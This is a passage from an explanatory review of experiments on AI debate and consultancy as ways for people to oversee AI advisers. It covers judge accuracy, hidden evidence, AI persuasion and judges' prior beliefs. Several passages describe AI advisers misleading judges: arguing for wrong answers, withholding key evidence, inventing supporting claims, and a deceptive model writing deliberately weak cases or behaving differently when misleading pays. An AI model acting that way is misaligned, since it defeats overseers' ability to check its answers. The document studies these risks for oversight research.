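| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

This time an AI opponent helped people by ten points, as much as a human opponent had in the first study. People benefited whether they questioned the advisers themselves or only read a finished transcript, and being able to ask questions didn't make debates more accurate.

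Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the advisers were, measured by how often an AI judge chose an adviser's answer, whether or not it was right. The judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters did.

Accuracy falls under consultancy partly because half the consultants defend the wrong answer. If consultants always convinced the judge, the judge would be right exactly half the time. If they only sometimes convince the judge, extra persuasiveness lowers accuracy only if it helps those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, as it did here. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models were already good at defending right answers because their training had encouraged honesty, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

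In a debate, both sides can become more persuasive, so the judge benefits only if the side with the right answer gains more. That side did gain more in a tournament of twenty debaters, and the pattern held with three AI judges. A debater with the right answer can usually find real passages that support it, and better debaters used more genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, an adviser could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true.

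There is less evidence about human judges. In a separate experiment with 519 judgments, Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two less persuasive models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1. Human judges were less accurate in these debates than in any of the debates between GPT-4 models, where their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. Their accuracy also depended less on whether a consultant was defending the right or the wrong answer, which suggests that the weaker models were less able to mislead them. However, each experiment used a different batch of questions, and some batches may have been harder.

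The first study's results go in the same direction. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Neither change is statistically significant, and a rough calculation suggests that a difference this large between the two changes could arise by chance more than one time in ten. People seem to judge debates more accurately when the debaters are stronger. A stronger consultant plausibly makes them less accurate, but the evidence for this comes mainly from AI judges.

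### How much of the gap is missing evidence

A judge can go wrong in a consultancy because the decisive passage never appears, because the judge defers to the consultant, or because someone argues or reads badly. Both research teams read the transcripts of the wrong judgments and recorded the causes, sometimes more than one per mistake. The table converts their percentages into mistakes per 100 sessions. The human advisers are from the first study and the AI advisers from the second.

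| Mistakes per 100 sessions | Human consultancy | Human debate | AI consultancy | AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong judgments | 26 | 16 | 22 | 12 |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 14 | – | 16 | – |
| Adviser with the right answer used the evidence poorly | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Judge overlooked something the advisers had shown | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | not recorded | – | 3 | – |

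Missing evidence contributed to 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies and 74% of those in AI consultancies. Without these mistakes, consultancy would have been more accurate than debate in both studies. Plain deference was much less common, occurring in about 3% of sessions.

Debate didn't entirely solve the problem of missing evidence. In 7 or 8 debates out of 100, the judge chose the wrong answer partly because the debater with the right answer had used the evidence poorly, usually by failing to quote a useful passage. How much an opponent helps depends on how well it searches, so better debaters might prevent some of these mistakes.

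The counts have two weaknesses, though. The researchers knew the right answer when they read the transcripts. They also examined only the wrong judgments, so we don't know how often a consultant hid the key passage and the judge still chose correctly. If that was common, hidden evidence may be a less complete explanation than the table suggests.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues let advisers show quotations but make no arguments, and an AI judge became more accurate in both set-ups. The judge became less accurate when advisers could make arguments but not show quotations. Arguments therefore seem to help the side with the wrong answer, even when the judge also sees real evidence.

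A mistake caused by missing evidence also doesn't prove that the judge adjusted too little for it, because even an ideal judge would sometimes choose wrongly. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or there is none. Buyers had the same difficulty when a silent seller might have had no proof to show.

A judge convinced by a human consultant should be about 69% confident that the consultant is right. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74%, so if half the consultants were right, those who were right must have convinced the judge about 88% of the time. The share of convincing consultants who were right is therefore 88 / (88 + 40), or about 69%. The judge in *The Cool War* who gave the wrong answer a 60% probability was mistaken but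 not overconfident by this standard.

In human consultancies, judges tended to be more confident than their accuracy justified. In human debates, they tended to be underconfident, except when they claimed to be at least 90% sure. Their average score in human consultancies was −1.24, of which about 0.2 was the penalty for asking for more rounds. The remaining −1.04 is no better than they would have scored by always saying 50%, even though they were right 74% of the time, because their confident mistakes cancelled out what they gained from being right. If they had said 74% every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds.

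This is the closest either study comes to detecting the failure in the earlier experiments, where people allowed too little for what they hadn't seen. But judges in human debates also scored lower than their accuracy would have allowed, by about 0.12 compared with 0.21 in consultancies, so hearing only one side doesn't explain all of the overconfidence. And unlike Enke, the researchers couldn't calculate what a judge should have concluded from a particular set of quotations.

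These studies also cannot separate the effect of an opponent showing the judge new passages from the effect of answering the other side's arguments. That requires double consultancy, in which the judge reads both cases but neither side replies to the other.

### Advisers who are wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues had two reasons for making the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, even though few people would regularly consult such an adviser. First, it gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate, where one of the two answers is always right. Second, it represents a worst case for a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a plausible false one, the model may learn to give answers that sound true but aren't.

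The assignment makes the comparison fair, but it also determines how bad consultancy looks. Suppose a human consultant were right nine times out of ten, and judges reacted to right and wrong consultants as they did in the study. Their accuracy would be

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%,

which is slightly better than in the human debates. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 75%, because judges doubted it so often when it was right. At even odds the weaker consultant did less harm than the stronger one, but if both were usually right, it would be the worse one to consult. Someone who simply believed a consultant like this every time would be right 90% of the time, more often than the judges in either kind of debate.

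Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would presumably trust it more, so these figures aren't predictions. But they do show that the ten-point gap, which measures how much an opponent helps when the adviser is as likely to be wrong as right, doesn't estimate how much one would help with everyday advice. Making the adviser wrong half the time is a reasonable way to test protection against an AI system that might be trying to mislead its overseer. Letting the consultant choose its own answer would be closer to ordinary use.

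The kind of disadvantage the judge has also matters. In both studies, the judge lacked information that the debaters had. When Khan and colleagues gave a weaker AI judge the same information as the debaters, debate didn't improve its answers, though they thought the approach might be worth retrying with better models.

### A single AI advocate in 2026

In the first study, GPT-4 was a clumsier advocate than a student debater, but leading AI models no longer are, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people in the UK chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

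In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points further than a chat on an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In a later experiment, an AI system raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

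The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. They wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate.

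The story experiments limited how much an adviser could write, so they may understate what a consultant like this could do. A system that can find 37 claims for almost any position effectively has a very large pool of evidence, and a careful listener should take this into account.

But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether listeners do. The last experiment measured donations, but most of the others measured opinions about policy, which have no agreed right answer, so a larger change of opinion could mean that people were misled or that they learned something. The researchers also didn't vary what the persuaders left out or what listeners knew about it, so we can't calculate how much people should have adjusted. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. People may have heard the other side or forgotten the conversation. Each conversation had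 only one persuader, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect would have survived a reply from an equally capable opponent.

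## Reading arguments for both answers without a rebuttal

The hidden-story experiments left open whether an opponent helps by showing what the first adviser left out or by rebutting the first adviser's claims. If judges mainly need to see the missing side, a written case for each answer would be enough, without a debate.

### How much the rebuttal adds

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares four arrangements, using questions about the same kind of story. The advisers were copies of a small AI model, Llama 3 8B. They could read the story, and each gave two speeches. The judge was another AI model, GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human judges' decisions in the two earlier story experiments. It saw only the speeches and the quotations in them, and it couldn't ask questions.

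| Arrangement | What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer, which is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The speeches for each answer in a separate session, after which the researchers average the two results | 72% |
| Double consultancy | The speeches for both answers together | 75% |
| Debate | The speeches for both answers together, where each debater has seen the opponent's first speech before writing a second | 77% |

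Ensembled consultancy corrects for a judge who is too trusting. Suppose the judge reads the case for answer A and gives A an 80% probability, then separately reads the case for answer B and gives B 70%. The second judgment is the same as giving A 30%, so the average for A is 55%. Averaging cancels out the judge's general readiness to agree, leaving only the difference in strength between the two cases.

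Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. Weighing both cases separately accounts for four of those points, and reading them side by side accounts for another three. That leaves at most two points for the rebuttals, and even those may instead come from how the advisers were trained. The advisers in all three kinds of consultancy had trained to persuade a judge on their own, while the debaters had trained against an opponent. During training, the debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. The consultants became repetitive, and by the end 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. Training against an opponent may therefore lead advisers to show more evidence, even if the judge gets little from the rebuttals.

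The researchers also trained debaters to give only one speech each, so that neither could reply to the other. The judge was as accurate in these debates as in the two-speech ones.

One of the transcripts suggests why the replies helped so little. The debaters disagree about why a family is travelling. One quotes Reba, who hopes to have many children, as evidence that the family are missionaries who want to colonise planets. The other quotes the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars as evidence that the family want to make money. In the second round, each accuses the other of misinterpreting the quotation. Either could make this accusation whichever answer was right, so a judge who can't read the story learns almost nothing from it.

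This judge got most of the benefit of these debates from reading an argument for each answer without rebuttals, but that doesn't show that rebuttals are useless in general. The advisers were much weaker than leading AI models, and better debaters might write more useful rebuttals. A human judge might also respond to a good rebuttal differently from the AI judge. Later rounds can also bring new evidence. In the *Cool War* debate, for example, the human debater first mentioned the planted invoice in the third round.

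### People questioning a model that is usually right

The advisers in that experiment argued for the wrong answer as often as the right one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested written arguments for both answers on people whose adviser was usually right. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each four hard questions with two possible answers. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know.

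Each person first guessed the answer and gave a probability. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the internet, and gave a new probability. The instructions said that the model was right most of the time but not always. In fact, when the researchers had asked it the questions directly, it had been right on exactly three of each person's four. Half the people also read an argument for each answer, written by an AI model, before they started their conversation. (Recchia and colleagues name GPT-3.5 as the writer in one place and GPT-4 in another.)

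| Measure | No written cases | Cases for both answers | Status of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 69% | 73% | Planned; no significant difference |
| Average move towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 | Significant in a planned analysis, but not one of the hypotheses |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 | Planned as a secondary analysis; significant |
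| Accuracy when the model's answer was wrong | Lower | Higher | Exploratory; significant |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A rise of 1.07 multiplies the odds by about 2.9, which would take someone from 50% to 74%. A rise of 1.60 multiplies them by about 5, which would take the same person to 83%. Someone who knew nothing about a question except that a model with a 75% success rate had chosen A should give A a probability of 75%, a rise of 1.10 from 50%. So on average, the people who read both cases trusted the model about as much as its success rate justified, and the others trusted it too much. This benchmark is rough, because people also learned things from their conversations, and large mistakes in both directions can cancel out in an average.

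The written cases may simply have made people more cautious. Across both groups, people moved further towards the model's answer when it was right (1.51) than when it was wrong (0.80), so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues predicted that reading both cases would improve this ability, but found no significant effect. Similarly, listing contrary reasons in the trivia experiments lowered people's confidence without helping them decide which answers to doubt.

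More caution would explain the Brier scores too. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, so people score worse for being unsure of right answers as well as for being sure of wrong ones. Because the model was usually right, people who trusted it confidently scored well. Recchia and colleagues warn that the difference might not appear with a less reliable model. The size of the scores suggests that they add up the errors for both answers. If so, someone who gave the model's answer a 75% probability every time would have scored 0.375. The people who read both cases did no better, despite spending about seven minutes on each question.

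Neither group was more accurate than the model alone. The group without written cases was significantly less accurate, while the other group's 73% was too close to the model's 75% to tell whether they differed. When the model's direct answer was wrong, people in the two groups combined chose the right answer in only 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had noticed contradictions in its replies or had combined several replies to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would be less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deceiving.

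### When the second case costs more than it saves

A case for the other answer helps when the adviser is wrong, because it gives the judge a reason to disagree. When the adviser is right, the same case can talk the judge out of a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues didn't detect this loss in their experiment, although they note that Kenton and colleagues had found one with AI judges. Whether the second case improves accuracy overall depends on how often the adviser is right. If that share is r, the second case helps when

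(1 − r) × accuracy gained when the adviser is wrong > r × accuracy lost when the adviser is right.

The example in the table below assumes that a judge who hears only the adviser is correct 90% of the time when the adviser is right and 30% of the time when the adviser is wrong. For a judge who reads both cases, it uses 82% and 62%, the double-consultancy results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* for questions that the advisers' own model would have answered correctly and incorrectly. It also assumes that these two results would apply to other advisers, and that judges wouldn't change their behaviour as the adviser became more reliable.

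| How often the adviser is right | Always accept the adviser's answer | Hear only the adviser (assumed) | Read both cases (assumed to carry over) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 81% |

With these values, reading the second case raises the judge's accuracy by 32 points when the adviser is wrong and lowers it by 8 points when the adviser is right. It therefore raises overall accuracy as long as the adviser is right less than 80% of the time. Different assumptions would change that threshold, but there will be a threshold whenever the second case sometimes misleads the judge.

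The judge could avoid the loss in the bottom row by taking the adviser's record into account. Suppose she reads both cases before finding out which answer the adviser prefers. She disagrees with the adviser 62% of the time when it is wrong and 18% of the time when it is right, a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1 in its favour, and her disagreement lowers them to about 5.5 to 1. She should still accept the adviser's answer, but with 85% confidence instead of 95%. If the adviser is right only 75% of the time, her disagreement makes the other answer slightly more likely, at 53%.

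A judge who reasoned like this would be right 95% of the time in the bottom row, not 81%. She would almost never overrule a reliable adviser because of the second case, but she could use it to decide which answers to check further. To do this, she needs to know how reliable the adviser is on questions like this one, which is hard to establish when no one can check the answers. The adviser's past record is also a poor guide if the adviser behaves differently when it can gain by misleading her.

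Judges can outperform a reliable adviser if they know things that the adviser doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they sent the model more than one message. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some people succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this. But if this explanation is right, people's advantage over the model alone should shrink as models get better at the questions people can already answer.

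### Looking for the missing side online

People can also look for evidence themselves instead of reading a second case. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 UK freelancers 48 questions each, on the same kinds of subject. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew it was sometimes wrong.

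Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and the list included looking up exactly what each word meant.

The lists didn't help. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. In the first of two waves, the group with lists did significantly worse, although this comparison was exploratory and the difference disappeared in the second wave. Experts had judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

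In another exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when each right answer earned a $15 bonus. The increase is a clear sign that people weighed what they found incorrectly. Weighing it correctly would sometimes make a person more confident in a wrong answer, but on average it would move their log-odds towards the right one.

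Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A freelancer who confirmed one claim in GPT-4's reasoning may have taken this as support for the model's conclusion. This is plausible, but people might also have misread legal or medical sources they weren't trained to understand, or found websites that repeated the same mistake. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare people who saw GPT-4's answer with a large group who researched the same questions without seeing it.

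Ten people used only web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answer, and were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had seen it. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers in the main study, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answer made the others less accurate, but the result gives no sign that it improved their accuracy.

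None of the freelancers read an argument for the other answer. The lists contained facts to check but no question about how good the opposing case was, whereas the jury-prediction students had to rate the side they hadn't seen. So we can't tell from this study whether reading a written case for the other answer would have stopped the freelancers' confidence from rising.

### Checking a single model without an opponent

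A judge who has only one model can ask it to argue for both answers. But a deceptive model could steer her to the wrong answer by writing a weak case for the right one, and she might not notice. In double consultancy and debate, each case comes from an adviser trained to win.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes another approach, in which the judge decides what the model must show. Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before discussing it, the organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. She then picks requirements from the list at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after a number of passes that she set in advance. Because she chooses what to check, she knows how the evidence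 was selected, and the model can't steer her away from a conflict.

The number of checks she needs depends on how likely each one is to find a problem. If a schedule breaks one of 100 requirements, a random check has a 1% chance of picking that one. If she also carries out only 90% of her checks correctly, her chance of catching the problem each time is at least 0.9%. To keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, she needs n checks such that

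0.991ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which means 332 checks, far more than most people would do.

A shorter list makes this easier, but the organiser's mistakes can also lead her to reject a good schedule. With ten requirements and the same 90% reliability, she would need 32 checks. If every mistake led to a rejection, a good schedule would pass all 32 only about 3% of the time. If she made one mistake in a thousand checks, she would need 29, and a good schedule would pass at least 97% of the time, provided the model always supplied the right entries. Extra checks protect against false claims but also create more chances to reject true ones, so the method works best when each check is very easy to do correctly.

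She can follow up anything suspicious in some rounds, as long as she keeps a fixed chance of a random check in every round and counts each pass as correspondingly weaker evidence. But she needs records she can trust and a complete list of requirements, so the method won't work for many of the questions people ask AI systems. A lawyer's advice, for example, seldom breaks down into such a list.

No one has tested the method with people. The researchers did run simulations in which one AI model questioned another, but the questioner chose its own challenges and didn't use random checks or a set threshold. The results of this informal questioning depended heavily on the subject. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers without change and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder set, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32%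 of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder answers and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

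## Debate before judges who start with a mistaken belief

The judges in the hidden-story experiments had never read the stories, so they started with no opinion about them. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore didn't test debate on people with strong existing views. People who ask an AI a question often already have an opinion about the answer. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers who described AI debate in 2018 warned that people tend to believe what they want to hear, which might override the benefit of debate.

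A mistaken belief is a different obstacle from missing evidence. An opponent could help the *Cool War* judge by mentioning the planted invoice, but a judge who already believes the wrong answer can see all the evidence and still choose wrongly. Suppose the arguments in a debate favour the right answer with a likelihood ratio of 4. A judge who initially gives the right answer a 50% chance should move to 80%. A judge who starts at 10% should move to 31%, so she will still pick the wrong answer even though she weighed the arguments correctly. She may do worse if she also lets her belief decide which arguments to take seriously.

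### A question about supersonic aircraft

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who started with correct or mistaken beliefs about ten little-known developments in science and technology. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of more specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement was that humans have developed aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and the false one was that they haven't managed to do so reliably.

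One of the specific pairs of statements was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the United States paid for exploratory research, then changed its priorities after concluding that supersonic commercial flight wasn't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked is more likely to choose the false statement.

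The participants first chose between the general statements, which let the researchers recruit roughly equal numbers with correct and mistaken beliefs. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Afterwards they chose again. Each person judged one case and was told not to look anything up. The study kept 507 people's answers, although the group sizes in its results add up to 493.

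In the debate about American policy, one adviser says that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had banned civil supersonic flights in 1973. The other replies, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." It had to argue this because the rules required each debater to stay consistent with the general statement on its side. The judges had no verified quotations, so a judge who has never heard of Concorde has only the advisers' conflicting claims to go on, while one who remembers it can settle the question immediately.

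The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't ask experts to check them. The supposedly false statement about American policy is partly true, since the government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the programme in 1971. So some judges may have had a good reason for choosing a "wrong" answer.

### Did debate do better than consultancy?

The table shows the percentage of judges who chose the right specific statement before and after reading the debate or questioning the consultant.

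| Set-up | Judges | All judges | Correct general belief | Mistaken general belief | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% | 53 → 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% → 48.75% | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 57 → 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests), while the small drop after consultancy was not (p = 1.0). This doesn't show that debate was better than consultancy, because the difference between a significant change and a non-significant one can itself be due to chance. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges in the main text or the appendix.

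The published percentages allow a rough comparison of the debate and consultancy groups. Afterward, the debate group was 8.9 percentage points more accurate, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.3). It had also improved by 18.8 points more than the consultancy group, which is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.04, uncorrected). But the debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

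Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them with anyone. Including them brings the debate sample to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten points is therefore probably a better estimate of the gain than 16. A gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the advantage over consultancy remains uncertain even in the larger sample (p ≈ 0.1), mainly because only 80 people were in the consultancy group.

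### Related questions, confidence and votes

After the debate, the people in the middle row of the table answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight that disrupted the market, or a test flight that showed such aircraft weren't feasible. They were right 58.4% of the time, which isn't reliably better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%).

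Carro and colleagues compared this group with the people who answered the question they had read about. The two groups' final accuracy differed by only 0.8 points, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. However, the confidence interval runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the benefit might carry over completely or hardly at all. There is good reason to expect some transfer, because someone who stops believing that supersonic aircraft never worked can answer several more questions, not just the one that a missing fact about a 1970s policy would settle.

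Consultancy raised average confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy. Debate raised it by 10 points, and 74% of people who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis. As with the one-sided school articles, reading one side's case without a rebuttal seems to make people more confident.

Groups of three gave the most accurate answers when their votes were weighted in proportion to each voter's confidence. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028), while the accuracy of simple majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers formed the groups afterwards by combining individual answers.

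Much of this larger gain is arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

The majority is right 44% of the time when each member has a 46% chance of being right, and 63% of the time when each has a 59% chance. The 13-point improvement in individual accuracy in these groups can therefore become a 19-point improvement for the majority. Voting exaggerates the members' existing tendency, so it offers little protection against a mistake that most of them share. Groups in which most members held the mistaken general belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate, even with weighted votes.

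Discussing the debate in small groups was less useful. Among the participants who did this, accuracy stayed about the same (63.0% before and 62.2% after), while confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

People seldom care much about exascale computing, and the judges' average confidence before the debates was only about 58 out of 100. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have stronger views. They screened 650 people online and selected 34 whose beliefs matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges had to decide whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

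The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with relevant sources to cite. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions in either. As usual, the consultant was right half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind, many with the same people.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
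| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Unlike Carro and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues compare the two set-ups directly. Overall, final accuracy was 10 points higher with debate, and for judges with mainstream views it was 15.2 points higher (p < 0.01 for both). For sceptics it was 4.7 points higher. Rahman and colleagues describe this difference as not significant in the main text (p = 0.2) but give p < 0.01 for it in a caption. The lower value is hard to reconcile with only about 220 sessions in each set-up.

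Debate seems to have helped the mainstream judges more than the sceptics, but the evidence for this is also weak, because the difference in benefit wasn't significant (p = 0.13). Both groups were about equally accurate after debate. The apparent difference in benefit comes from the consultancies, where mainstream judges became less accurate and sceptics became more accurate.

Before hearing any adviser, the sceptics were also only two to four points less accurate than the other judges on the specific claims. A person can doubt the official account of the pandemic and still be right about cloth masks. This study therefore tests debate on people with opposed general views. The study by Carro and colleagues is the better test of debate on people with a mistaken general belief, because its general statements were themselves true or false.

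Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. Their Brier score was 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. If this is the usual form of the score, the judges in consultancies would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change.

### Why an opposing argument may not be enough

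Average accuracy rises when judges correct a wrong answer and falls when they abandon a right one, so it shows only the net effect. The two studies report enough figures to separate these changes.

| | COVID-19, debate | COVID-19, consultancy | Technology, debate | Technology, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that started right | 283 | 275 | 38 | 41 |
| Share of these that became wrong | 15% | 31% | 11% | 44% |
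| Judgments that started wrong | 165 | 173 | 54 | 39 |
| Share of these that became right | 45% | 46% | 35% | 41% |

In both studies, debate did not correct a larger share of mistaken judges than consultancy did. Debate had an advantage because judges who were already right were much less likely to change their minds when a second adviser defended their answer.

In the COVID-19 debates, only 45% of the judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. When a lone consultant argued for the right answer, 75% switched, so stubbornness can't be the only reason most judges in debates kept their wrong answer. The debater defending that answer probably gave them reasons to keep it, just as an opponent can help judges keep a correct answer.

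Rahman and colleagues write that a consultant's disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but their figures suggest that deference was more common. Judges changed their answers in 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them. They weren't very good at telling which consultants to follow, since about half of those who had started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it. About 63% of the changes judges made after debates were towards the right answer, compared with 48% after consultancies.

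In the COVID-19 debates, judges who started out wrong were less likely to end up right if they were more confident. 62% of the least confident ended up right, compared with 50% of the moderately confident and 33% of the most confident. A careful reasoner would show the same pattern, since a stronger belief should take more evidence to overturn. Neither study measured how strong the arguments were, so we can't tell whether the confident judges changed their beliefs too little.

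The arguments may have been weak evidence for anyone who couldn't check them, since each adviser would have made the same claims whether or not they were true. Someone choosing between two such claims will understandably prefer the one that fits what she already believes. The debate is more useful if it reminds her of something she knows, as the name "Concorde" might, or points to a source she trusts. Neither study tested whether verified quotations would have changed more of the mistaken judges' minds.

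### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges on the technology questions. These judges already knew most of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right about 85% of the time before hearing any adviser. Its accuracy fell to 79% after debate (p = .068) and to 77% after consultancy (p = .041). Here the researchers did compare the two set-ups directly and found no difference in final accuracy (p = 1.0). Of the four other proprietary models that judged debates, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%.

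The researchers gave the judges their starting beliefs by instructing each model to respond as someone who believed either the true or the false general statement. The average results don't show most of what happened.

| Judge and set-up | Average accuracy | Assigned a true belief | Assigned a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 51.5% → 48.0% | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |
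| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 52.3% → 50.8% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 51.5% → 52.5% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 53.8% → 60.9% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 52.5% → 53.8% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 50.3% → 60.1% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

GPT-5.2's average accuracy hardly changed after debate, but its accuracy rose by 13 points when it started with a true belief and fell by 11 when it started with a false one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy shifted in the same directions. The shifts were too small to be significant in this test, but they recurred in all seven of the researchers' experiments with panels of judges. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, lowering its accuracy when its initial belief was true and raising it when that belief was false.

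A debate always includes an argument that fits the judge's assigned belief, and Claude and GPT-5.2 seem to have used it to support that belief. A consultant argues against the assigned belief half the time, which leaves the judge with no argument for that belief. Human judges with mistaken general beliefs, however, became more accurate after debate. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did too, so the behaviour of Claude and GPT-5.2 isn't typical of all AI judges.

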